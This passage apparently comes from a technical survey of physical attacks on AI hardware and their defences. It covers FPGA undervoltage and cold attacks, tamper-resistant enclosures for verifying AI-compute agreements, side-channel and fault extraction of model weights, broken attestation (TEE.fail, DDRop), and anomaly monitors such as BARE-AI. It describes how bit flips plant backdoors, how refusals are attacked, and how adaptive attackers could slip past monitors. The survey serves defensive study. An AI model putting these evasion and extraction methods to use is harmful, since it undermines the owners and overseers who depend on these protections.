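Mitard and colleagues tested an attack that lowers the supply voltage of reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), using AMD and Microchip devices on laboratory boards. With an ordinary power supply, the voltage on the Microchip board took 62 milliseconds to fall, and both the clock alarm and the voltage alarm went off. With a faster signal source, the voltage fell in 430 billionths of a second, and neither alarm went off. The attack was more likely to succeed on this chip when its clock ran slowly. On the AMD chips, the attack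 always worked at the clock speeds they tried, even when the voltage took 80 millionths of a second to fall.

They also bypassed the alarm system of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, which they ran on an AMD FPGA. The alarm system's fastest response takes four clock ticks, or about 167 billionths of a second.

Reading the data takes more equipment. With the chip frozen, the team scanned a register with a laser and could tell a 0 from a 1. They also recovered the first byte of an encryption key by sending radio-frequency signals into the power supply and measuring how the stored bits affected the signals. They didn't extract a whole key, though an attacker could repeat the procedure for the other bytes. The laser equipment rents for a few hundred dollars an hour. The attacker needs access to the circuit board and may have to remove capacitors that would slow the voltage drop.

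The proposed fix erases the key without waiting for the clock. Some registers have a separate reset input that still works at the low voltage, and the team connected the alarm directly to it. Resetting every bit to 0 would briefly leak information, because the power used depends on how many bits were 1. To prevent this, the team stored each bit and its opposite in a pair of registers, one that resets to 0 and one that resets to 1, and chose at random which one holds the real bit. A reset then changes either both registers or neither, at random, whatever the real bit was. Adding both the clock sensor and this fix to a small encryption circuit raised its power use by 23%, lowered its top speed by 23% and roughly tripled its logic.

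Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) and AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* both recommend this kind of fix to customers, although AMD had not confirmed that it works. In December 2025, AMD listed two product families as affected and 12 more products as under investigation, including the Kria modules it offers for vision AI.

About a year later, *Chypothermia* (Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) showed that combining the voltage drop with cold could defeat the fix. On many modern chips, signals travel more slowly at low temperatures, so the chain that detects a stopped clock takes longer to respond. At room temperature, the improved sensor on an AMD board detected the voltage drop and erased the key. In a chamber at −36 °C, it didn't respond in time and the key survived. The board's temperature alarm was set to −40 °C, so it didn't go off. The team confirmed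 that the key was intact by waking the chip, not by reading the frozen chip with a laser.

Raising the temperature limit would stop this attack, but then the device might erase its key on a cold day. Dana and colleagues instead surrounded the sensor with 1,500 small heating circuits that turn on when the chip gets too cold. In the reported test, with surroundings at −36 °C, the heaters warmed the chip from −29 to −22.5 °C, and the sensor detected the attack again. They increased the chip core's power use from 30 to 323 milliwatts, but only in the cold. An attacker might be able to cancel the heating by cooling the surroundings another six or seven degrees, unless the heaters produce more heat as the chip gets colder.

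### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Heat is a particular problem for AI accelerators, the chips that run large models. Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure has to release the heat while keeping probes out. Air could pass through metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, or a sealed liquid loop could transfer its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall.

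Repairs are also harder, since opening the enclosure looks like an attack. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure with 72 of them has a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that the rest can keep working when one fails. This adds cost, and some network layouts work poorly with a missing chip.

The battery limits how long a device can sit in storage. A small 1,000 milliamp-hour battery lasts about 11 years if the sensors draw 10 microamps, but a little over two years if they draw 50. On a drone, the battery and enclosure also add weight.

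After a false alarm, a bank can load its keys into a replacement module from a backup, but a drone that erases its key in flight may lose the model it needs to navigate. According to Dana and colleagues, designers of military drones usually don't use the temperature sensor as a tamper alarm for this reason. A carmaker could postpone erasure until the car has stopped, but an attacker could then gain time by making a parked car register movement. A sensitive alarm also lets a vandal easily disable a device, for instance with a can of freeze spray.

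### False signals at a working sensor

A sensor has to receive signals from outside the enclosure, so a camera needs a window and a satellite receiver needs an antenna. A spoofed signal enters the same way as a real one, so it doesn't trigger the tamper alarm.

A metal case can still help against radio waves that enter through wiring, because it shields the wires inside. If the case also encloses the cable between a camera and its computer, it can stop someone from connecting a device to that cable. The case doesn't affect the light that enters the camera's lens.

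### Enclosures for AI accelerators

Some researchers want to use tamper-resistant enclosures to check what owners do with their AI accelerators. If several countries agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want evidence that the others were complying, but none would want to reveal its models. The potential attacker would then be the hardware's owner, with full physical access and perhaps the resources of a state.

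*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the best-known proposal, flexHEG, in which an enclosure contains an AI chip and a second, simpler processor. The second processor monitors data going to and from the chip, checks it against agreed rules and signs a statement of the result. Without the enclosure, the owner could feed this processor false data or steal its signing key.

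For verifying past use, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient, because inspectors can look for damage later. They don't need to check every device. If a fraction $f$ of the enclosures shows damage and inspectors examine $n$ chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 1% of a large data centre's enclosures are damaged, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is damaged. This assumes that inspectors recognise the damage, and Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable.

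Seals that reveal tampering aren't enough to enforce a promise about future use, because a country that leaves an agreement wouldn't care if inspectors found them broken. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne suggest sending a surge from charged capacitors through the chip, which might work with existing hardware. Another option is to build in tiny fuses that permanently change the chip's circuits, but this requires a new chip design. They also mention a more experimental method, coating the chip with a reactive material that would burn its surface. A 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas covered the development and testing of self-destruction for GPUs.

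Some verification plans rely on weaker protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires the feature that controls which software a chip loads to be at least tamper-evident, and treats tamper-proofing as helpful but optional. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that tamper-evident chips, a category that it says includes seals and video surveillance, are one to five years away. It lists tamper-proof enclosures among the main difficulties of flexHEG. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, by the AI safety organisation MIRI, proposes adding enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections to existing data centres. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored computers.

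Developers have built some of this hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, and a team listed by PL Network reports demonstrating prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware. TamperSec, which develops enclosures for AI hardware, claims in a job advertisement posted on LessWrong by jonathan h that its product prevents changes to chips at the scale of nanometres. None of these descriptions includes results from an independent attempt to break in. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that new accelerators with built-in protection would take about four to eight years to replace older hardware in leading AI development. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators would be faster. They think a state could probably break the best enclosures available today, though they couldn't estimate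 the cost per device.

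## Can encrypted memory and attestation protect a model from whoever holds the machine?

Encrypted memory and attestation protect a model well against an intruder who controls only the machine's software, as long as someone keeps that machine up to date. They protect it much less against a person who can open the machine. Researchers have defeated the main server versions with equipment costing under $1,000, and Intel and AMD say these products aren't meant to stop physical attacks. Someone who holds a device can also measure what leaks from the chip while it computes with the decrypted weights.

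### Reading a network from its emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic field vary with the work it does. The coarse pattern of this variation reveals the network's structure, because larger layers take longer and different kinds of layer repeat their loops in different ways. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combines timing with electromagnetic measurements to distinguish between network designs.

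TPUXtract, which Kurian, Dubey and colleagues published in 2025, works on previously unseen model designs. It uses electromagnetic recordings to work out the type, size and other settings of each layer, but it does not recover the weights. On Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices, it was right 99.91% of the time. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) looks at how to retrofit side-channel protection to these accelerators.

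To recover a weight, an attacker has to analyze the chip's emissions statistically. As a simplification, suppose a chip emits slightly more when the number it is handling has more ones in binary, and the attacker knows the input but not the weight. If the weight is 3, inputs of 3 and 5 give products of 9 (1001 in binary) and 15 (1111), so the input of 5 should cause the stronger emission. If the weight is 5, the products are 15 (1111) and 25 (11001), so the input of 3 should cause the stronger emission. The attacker records the emissions from many computations, predicts the emissions for every possible weight, and keeps the weight whose predictions correlate best with the recordings.

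The attack is feasible because the attacker can solve for one weight at a time. Nine 8-bit weights have about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations, but guessing each weight separately takes only 2,304 guesses (9 × 256).

*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied the method to Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small commercial computer with a GPU. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, the attack recovered weights and biases from about 15 million recordings made over 10 days with a probe close to the GPU. The attack needs that many recordings because the signal is faint. In $n$ recordings, chance alone produces correlations of around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.00026 for 15 million. A true correlation of 0.001 is about four times as large as that noise. With only 100,000 recordings, the noise would hide it.

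The BarraCUDA attacker also has to know the network's structure and choose its inputs, which is realistic with a purchased or captured device on a bench. If a whole fleet uses the same weights, the attacker only needs to extract them from one device.

Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this, since the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Designers can split each weight $w$ into two parts, $w - r$ and $r$, with a new random $r$ each time, and multiply the input by each part separately. Neither part on its own correlates with the weight. Splitting roughly doubles the number of multiplications, and an attacker with more recordings can still look for patterns in the two parts combined.

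### Reading a network from its faults

A fault can reveal a weight too. Suppose a score $y$ in the last layer includes the product $wx$, and the attacker flips the sign of $w$. The new score $y'$ contains $-wx$ instead, so

$$y - y' = 2wx, \qquad w = \frac{y - y'}{2x}$$

If the score drops from 3.1 to 2.7 and the activation $x$ is 0.5, the weight is 0.4. The attacker needs to see exact scores and know $x$, which they can compute if the earlier layers come from a public model. With a laser that can only turn a stored 0 into a 1, the attacker only needs to see whether the output changes. If it stays the same for many different inputs, the bit was probably already 1.

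### What a stolen copy is good for

A copy of the model has commercial value, and it also helps an attacker prepare almost every other attack on the model. Attackers need the weights to find which bits in memory would cause harm if flipped, and to use PrisonBreak, the attack on a language model's refusals. With a copy, someone designing a patch for a road sign can test millions of patterns on their own computer instead of sending suspicious pictures to the victim's system.

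An attacker can also use an incomplete copy. CoarseHammer needs only the network's structure, which TPUXtract recovers. A pattern that fools one network often fools a similar one, so an attacker may not need the exact value of every weight.

### From power-on to a signed report

Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server without letting the server's operator copy the weights. The company's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the server with others. Normally the hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can read all their memory. A trusted execution environment prevents that. Intel's version, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), works roughly as follows.

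1. The server goes through secure boot, a chain of signature checks like the one in Tesla's Autopilot computer. The first check uses a key or fingerprint fixed in the hardware.
2. The hypervisor asks for a protected virtual machine. The processor assigns it an encryption key that the hypervisor can't read, and encrypts everything the machine writes to memory.
3. While the machine's initial contents load, Intel's trusted firmware measures them, meaning that it computes a hash over them.
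4. The company sends a random number and asks for a report. The processor combines the number with the measurement, and a small Intel program signs the result with an attestation key. Another key on the same processor vouches for the attestation key, and a certificate from Intel vouches for that one.
5. The company checks the signatures and the random number, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and only then sends the key that decrypts its weights.

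The measurement in step 3 works like a chain. If $m_i$ is the value so far, $p_i$ the next piece of the initial contents and $H$ the hash function, then

$$m_{i+1} = H(m_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. Changing any piece changes the final value, and nobody can find a later piece that would change it back.

Large models run on GPUs, so the GPUs need protection of their own. Nvidia's Confidential Computing is available on its H100, H200, B100 and B200 server GPUs. It works with a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and the GPU produces a separate attestation report.

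### What the report leaves out

The measurement describes what the machine loaded. Suppose the machine loaded the right software at 9:00, a bit in a weight flipped at 9:10, and the company asks for another report at 9:15. The new report has a new signature and random number but the same measurement from 9:00, so it is valid even though the weight is now wrong. The launch measurement may not cover the weights at all, because in the sequence above they arrive after it is taken, and the software then has to check them itself.

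Attestation also doesn't detect attacks on the sensors. A robot with a blinded camera or a spoofed lidar would produce the same report as one with accurate sensor readings, because the firmware doesn't measure sensor data.

A report also doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by someone at the blockchain developer Ritual, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and at the time of the post it didn't sign anything that tied a TDX report to its own data centers. Anyone with a TDX server elsewhere could run the same firmware and get a report that looked the same.

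A valid attestation report can come from a different machine than the one receiving the data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation to an encrypted internet connection. In every case, an attacker could get the client to verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a malicious one (SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026)). The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

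### One old block of memory

Protected memory can have three properties. Secrecy means outsiders can't read the data, integrity means the processor detects altered data, and freshness means it detects when an earlier copy has replaced the current data. Encryption alone provides only secrecy.

Suppose one block of a server's memory records whether customer 17 may use a model. In the morning the record is "yes", which the processor encrypts and stores as A. At noon the owner withdraws permission, so the processor encrypts "no" and stores the result, B, in the same place. An attacker with access to the memory then replaces B with a saved copy of A. The processor decrypts A with the correct key, gets "yes", and gives customer 17 access. The attacker can do this without breaking the encryption or reading A.

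An integrity tag doesn't help here. The processor computes such a tag $t$ from a secret key $k$, the block's address $a$ and its encrypted contents $C$:

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(a, C)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that no longer matches its memory block if someone alters the block or moves it to another address. But an attacker who saved an earlier copy of the block and its tag can restore both, and they will still match.

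To get freshness, the processor adds a counter $n$ that goes up with every write:

$$t = \text{MAC}_k(a, n, C)$$

When the counter goes from 1 to 2 at noon, the morning's tag fails because it was made with 1. The counters have to be stored where the attacker can't restore their old values, but a terabyte of memory has about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, far too many for the chip to hold all their counters. The usual solution is a tree, in which counters in memory protect groups of other counters, up to a single counter on the chip. With eight counters to a group, the tree has 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte, and the processor may have to check several levels for one memory access.

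Intel's first trusted execution environment, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protected a small amount of memory on personal computers with encryption, integrity checks and replay protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel dropped integrity and replay protection from the server versions when it raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The server versions' encryption is also deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An observer can tell when a value recurs at an address, even without knowing what the value is.

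Encryption without integrity protection makes it much harder to plant a backdoor by flipping bits, whether through Rowhammer or another method, but it may make disabling the model easier. These systems encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and flipping a single bit of the encrypted data scrambles the whole block on decryption, so the attacker can no longer pick which bit of a weight to change. Each block holds eight bfloat16 weights. If all eight become random numbers, the chance that at least one has its top exponent bit set, which usually makes it enormous, is over 99%.

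### Hardware on the memory bus

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Researchers published three attacks that use one in autumn 2025 and a fourth in September 2026. All four require control of the server's software and brief physical access, both of which a dishonest operator has. The table lists their main results from laboratory tests on commercial server processors. SEV-SNP is AMD's counterpart to TDX.

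| Attack | Memory type | What it defeated | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | SGX and SEV-SNP: access to protected memory | $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | SGX: stolen signing key, forged reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | SGX and TDX: stolen signing keys, forged reports; SEV-SNP: keys stolen from a protected virtual machine | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | TDX: forged measurement, access to protected memory; also works against SGX and SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

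WireTap and TEE.fail steal the key that signs attestation reports by passively observing encrypted memory traffic. To make a signature, the processor computes a table of intermediate values, then looks up entries according to a secret number. The attacker sees the encrypted entries when the processor writes them and again when it reads them back. Because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can match each read to a table entry. If the table has 16 entries, each match reveals four bits of the secret number. Once the attacker has the whole number, they can calculate the signing key with simple arithmetic. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

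Whoever has that key can sign any report. According to the Ritual post, the TEE.fail team forged one with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification still gave it the highest trust level. For a model owner, this is worse than a leak from a single server, because the forged report passes step 5 and the owner then sends the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

TEE.fail was the only one of the three 2025 attacks that also affected GPU attestation. Nvidia's reports weren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. They did this with dstack, a tool for running protected applications, and showed that a chat program for language models could pass Nvidia's check while running with no protection. They didn't break the GPU's own encryption. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure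 enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) notes that all these tests used copies of the services, so no real customer lost data.

Battering RAM interferes with the memory by redirecting the processor's accesses to different addresses, which the newer DDR5 command format blocks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by stopping writes from reaching the memory. In the example of customer 17, the "no" would never arrive, and the morning's "yes" would still be there.

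In TDX, the most important writes set up page tables, which determine what memory a virtual machine can reach. When Intel's firmware clears space for a new table, DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps contents the attacker placed there earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues used this in two ways. They overwrote the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled, so that a machine with a backdoor passed attestation as a trusted one. They also damaged the encrypted settings of a victim's machine. The damaged settings decrypt to random noise, so each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which lets the operator read everything. They then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual.

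The debug attack works only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode stops it by adding cryptographic integrity tags, but the forged measurement works in both modes. This is because the optional mode blocks tampering with memory that belongs to someone else's key, and here the attacker changes data under their own key. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

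### What the chip makers promise

Intel considers these attacks out of scope. Intel (2025) says its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access, and cites a 2021 paper in which it had already stated that limit. It therefore assigned no vulnerability number to WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends the optional integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position on the TEE.fail attack. A spokesman told Goodin that full protection would involve significant trade-offs in cost.

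AMD also considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP, so it announces no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to technologies such as TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs.

The companies published these limits before the attacks, but they also promoted the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is a main concern. HD Moore, a veteran security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised to see physical access excluded "when it's the entire point." Goodin also found more than a dozen organisations whose descriptions of the protection were confusing, misleading or false.

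Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. Changes since 2025 have mostly been in efforts to establish who controls a machine. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a statement a data centre can sign to confirm that a particular processor belongs to it. According to the Ritual post, the tools for it weren't available yet, and AMD had announced nothing similar. A group of companies has started Proof of Cloud, in which people inspect hardware and confirm which provider has it. Checking processors one by one is slow, and neither scheme would reveal a technician who installs an interposer afterwards.

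### Three attackers

A trusted execution environment is well worth having against remote intruders. It stops someone who takes over a server's operating system from copying the weights straight out of memory, unless they also exploit a flaw in the protection itself. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor reroutes the memory accesses of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. Start-up checks then pass even though essential memory protections were never set up, and the attacker can read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, and a model's owner can refuse to send weights to a machine whose report shows outdated firmware.

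Against a dishonest host, the value of encrypted memory and attestation depends almost entirely on who the host is. A large cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, all of which make it harder for someone to install an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still manage it, such as a technician with access to the racks, someone who handles the server during delivery, or an official with a legal order. If the owner knows nothing about the host, a valid attestation report is now weak evidence that the model is protected. According to the Ritual post, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A model's owner can do the same by accepting only particular processors in places it trusts.

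An owner who is mainly worried about wrong answers can also run the same model with several hosts and compare the results. As long as one host is honest, a wrong answer from another will show up as a disagreement. But this makes the weights harder to keep secret, because each additional host is another place to steal them from.

Someone who has captured a device has as much time as they want and doesn't care if it breaks. They can record its emissions for ten days or glitch its secure boot thousands of times. Memory encryption still prevents the easiest theft, reading the weights directly from the memory chips, but small devices may not have it. *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reports that a firmware update quietly removed the feature from some consumer processors, and that AMD promised to restore it after complaints.

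The weights are better protected if the key is not on the device when an attacker captures the device. A drone, for example, could pass attestation before each take-off, receive the key to its model by radio, and keep the key only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the drone is off when someone finds it, they cannot read the stored weights. If it is still running, the owner depends on an enclosure that detects the intrusion and erases the key in time.

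Manufacturers are starting to build more of this protection into the chip. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for AI in embedded devices. A second piece of silicon with sensors covers the back of the main chip, which won't start if someone removes or damages the cover. The chips also have an additional glitch detector. The first samples are due in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, so devices already in the field won't have these protections.

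## Can unusual execution patterns reveal a physical attack?

Unusual execution patterns can reveal an attack that ruins a model's accuracy or makes a chip skip a large part of its program. They are much less useful against a realistic false sensor signal, because the network processes it exactly as it would a true one. A single wrong number inside the network is also hard to find.

An execution pattern is anything measurable about a running computation, such as its timing or power use. A monitor can learn what is normal from attack-free operation and raise an alarm when something deviates. In principle, it can therefore detect attacks nobody has described yet, and it doesn't need a tamper-resistant enclosure.

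### What a monitor can measure

Instruction flow is the order in which a processor runs the steps of its program. Some processors can record every jump, and a monitor can compare the record with the paths the program allows. Timing is easier to measure than instruction flow. Hardware performance counters are registers that count events such as executed instructions, wrongly predicted jumps and cache misses (reads that go to main memory because the data isn't in the processor's own fast memory). A processor usually has only a few counters, so a monitor has to choose which events to count.

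Power use and electromagnetic emissions are the side channels that attackers use to steal models, but an owner can measure them too, with a separate device. Memory with ECC can count the errors it corrects or detects. Activation statistics, such as a layer's average activation or its share of zeros, are the most direct measure of what the network computes, but extra software or circuits have to calculate them while it runs. (Sensor residuals check the input, not the computation.)

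The table lists which signals each attack should disturb. "No" means the signal should look the same as in normal operation. Researchers have measured the effects marked "tested", in some cases only with simulated attacks. The other entries are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Instruction flow and timing | Performance counters | Power and emissions | Memory-error count | Activation statistics |
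|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally altered image | No (tested) | Yes (tested) | Yes (tested) | No | Yes (tested) |
| Printed patch | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| Realistic ghost object | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blinded camera | No | Perhaps | Probably | No | Probably |
| Glitch that ends a loop early | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Glitch that corrupts one activation | No | No | Hardly | No | Hardly |
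| Rowhammer in progress | No | Yes (tested) | Perhaps | Yes, with ECC (tested) | Not until a bit flips |
| Flipped weights that ruin accuracy | No | Perhaps | Probably | Yes, with ECC | Yes (tested) |
| Flipped weight that plants a backdoor | No | No | No | Yes, with ECC | Perhaps, when the trigger appears |
| Listening to emissions | No | No | No | No | No |

### The same operations for every input

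In most networks, the chip performs the same sequence of operations whatever a picture shows. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons needs 100,000 multiplications whether the picture is of a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Even ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, often runs as a single instruction that picks the larger of two numbers, without a jump.

In *EMShepherd*, Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial accelerator design on a laboratory board and found that its electromagnetic trace had the same number of segments for every picture. Only the signal's strength varied. In a larger network, the length of each layer's segment was proportional to the number of multiplications in that layer. A spoofed picture can therefore leave both the instruction flow and the timing unchanged.

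The same regularity makes some glitches easier to detect. If a program always executes the same number of instructions, any other number is suspicious. When Gaine and colleagues made a microcontroller stop after the first of a layer's 32 filters, it skipped about 97% of the layer's work. A simple instruction counter should detect that. A single skipped instruction is harder to detect, because the count stays the same if the processor runs a useless instruction instead, and on a busy device other programs may add to the count.

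Some systems do vary the amount of computation with the input. An accelerator may save time or energy by skipping multiplications by zero. If 60% of a layer's 1,536 activations are zero for an ordinary picture, each neuron in the next layer needs about 614 multiplications. If an attack lowers the share of zeros to 50%, each neuron needs 768, or 25% more. Networks with early exits stop computing once their confidence reaches a threshold, so an attack that lowers confidence also makes them slower.

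Language models generate their answers piece by piece, so longer answers take more time. Emissions from the hardware running the model also depend on the content. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how to extract a model's output and the user's prompt from these emissions.

This variation gives a monitor more to measure, but it also makes normal behavior harder to define. A long answer may only mean that someone asked a difficult question. Similarly, a program that processes a list of detected objects does more work when a ghost car appears, but it would do the same for a real car.

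### A trace that contradicts the answer

Even when a network performs the same operations on every picture, the numbers it computes differ, and they slightly affect the chip's power use and emissions. Researchers have used this effect to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give a wrong answer.

*AdvHunter* (2024) models normal event counts from performance counters with a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell curves, and flags inputs whose counts don't fit. Counts can differ between pictures. For example, if a program implements ReLU with a jump, the number of jumps depends on how many sums are negative. The paper's abstract reports effective detection on various datasets and networks, but mentions no physically spoofed inputs.

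EMShepherd uses a probe near the chip to record a trace of its electromagnetic emissions. Ding and colleagues trained small neural networks to guess from each segment of the trace what the picture showed. The best was right only 70% of the time on a dataset with ten types of clothing, but this was enough for another program to learn which combinations of guesses normally occur with each answer from the main network. If someone alters a picture of a sandal so that the main network answers "trousers", the trace still resembles that of a sandal, so the combination of guesses doesn't fit the answer.

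EMShepherd detected 91% of adversarial examples made with one method and 94% of those made with another, with the alarm set so that 10% of ordinary pictures also triggered it. Detection was nearly perfect for most types of clothing, but only about 66–75% for pictures altered so that the network would see T-shirts or shirts, which it often confused even without an attack. The detector needed 169 milliseconds after the network had finished, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.8 metres. It also needed about two billion measurements a second, and halving that rate reduced the accuracy of the guesses from 65% to 32%.

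In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) developed a simpler method for microcontrollers. Before deployment, they record the power use of the network's last layer for about 100 ordinary inputs of each class. During operation, a program compares each new trace with a reference trace for the class the network has just chosen. It raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. The last layer works best because the disturbance grows as it passes through the network.

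Researchers tested AdvScan on two commercial microcontrollers with networks that recognise digits, small colour pictures and spoken words. In 318,400 tests, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Running the check on the same chip before releasing each answer increased the total time from about 1 to 2.6 milliseconds.

This near-perfect result comes from favourable conditions. A microcontroller performs few operations at once, so each one clearly affects the power use. The signal is weaker in chips that run many operations in parallel. On a larger network with colour pictures, Ding and colleagues' programs guessed the content of a picture correctly only 27–49% of the time, partly because the researchers measured less often. AdvScan also needs recalibrating when the model changes or the chip ages. Paul and Zuzak point out that it can't distinguish an attack from a hardware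 fault.

They also tested an attacker who knows the method and shrinks the changes to an input until the alarm stops. In 500 trials with each type of attack, the changes were by then too small to fool the network. But a stronger attacker could search for an input whose activations just before the last layer match those of a real member of the wrong class. AdvScan measures only the last layer's power use, which should then look normal. Neither paper reports testing this attack.

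Neither study passed its altered pictures through a camera. Ding and colleagues loaded theirs onto the board as files, and Paul and Zuzak assumed an attacker without physical access. A printed patch could be easier to detect because its pattern is bolder. But rain and glare also change the activations, and these experiments didn't include them.

A realistic ghost object is a more basic problem for these methods, which look for a contradiction between the trace and the network's output. If nobody is there but spoofed sensor data closely resembles data from a real pedestrian, the network computes nearly the same numbers as it would for a real one and outputs "pedestrian", which is correct for that input. The trace then fits the output, so the methods find no contradiction.

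### BARE-AI and its activation counters

A flipped weight can disturb the activations much more than a slightly altered image does. Abumandour and colleagues measured how far the damage spreads by counting the activations that changed by more than 10%. The median share was 54% after one random flip in the high-precision numbers of ResNet18, and 1% after a flip in the 8-bit weights. But they found that the rare harmful flips among the 8-bit weights don't reliably spread further than harmless ones.

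*BARE-AI*, from October 2026, proposes circuits inside an accelerator that collect statistics on the activations of each layer. Its developers call them AI performance counters. The statistics include:

- the mean and variance;
- sparsity, the share of activations close to zero;
- entropy, which measures how evenly the activations spread over the possible values;
- energy, the sum of their squares;
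- skewness and kurtosis, which describe how lopsided the distribution is and how much extreme values contribute to it;
- cosine drift, the difference in direction between the list of activations and a stored reference list;
- spectral shift, a change in how quickly the activations vary from one position to the next.

The developers first record these statistics for an intact model and for the same model with flipped bits. They then train a classifier called PULSE to tell the two apart. It combines three programs by weighted vote: two that use many decision trees, and a small neural network that follows how the statistics change from layer to layer. The threshold for an anomaly is

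$$\tau = \mu + 2\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the clean measurements and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them exceed this threshold without any attack.

After an alarm, BARE-AI looks for the damaged layer. For each layer, it calculates how far each statistic has moved from its clean value, as a fraction of that value, and averages the results. If a layer's mean has risen from 20 to 25 and its sparsity has fallen from 60% to 45%, both have moved by a quarter, so the average is 0.25. It then flags layers where this average is unusually high.

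### How well BARE-AI detects flipped bits

The developers flipped bits in software, some at random and others chosen by several methods that search for harmful flips. BARE-AI detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models. Detection varied more across language models, from 74% for BERT-Large to 95% for an 8-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B. All of these language models are small by current standards.

Detection also depends on which part of a 32-bit weight the attacker changes.

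| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Fraction flips are the least harmful, so missing them matters less. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's 91.3% detection accuracy for a single random flip. A random flip in a 32-bit number has a 23 in 32 chance of hitting the fraction, so based on the table, accuracy should be about 79%. Even that seems high, given how little the lowest fraction bits change a weight. The two tests may have differed in unexplained ways.

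In another experiment, the attacker knew which statistics BARE-AI uses and chose flips and inputs that disturbed them as little as possible. BARE-AI still detected at least 93.8% of these attacks and missed at most 5.8%. When the developers trained PULSE on one method of choosing bits and tested it on another, accuracy fell only from 95.5% to 93.8%. These results are encouraging, but each defence's developers also designed the attacks, and an outside team might find better ways around it.

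They report no test with a backdoor. A weight altered to plant a backdoor has little effect until the trigger appears, so statistics for a whole layer would hardly change before then. BARE-AI might detect the unusually high activation that the trigger causes, but the model would already be producing the wrong answer.

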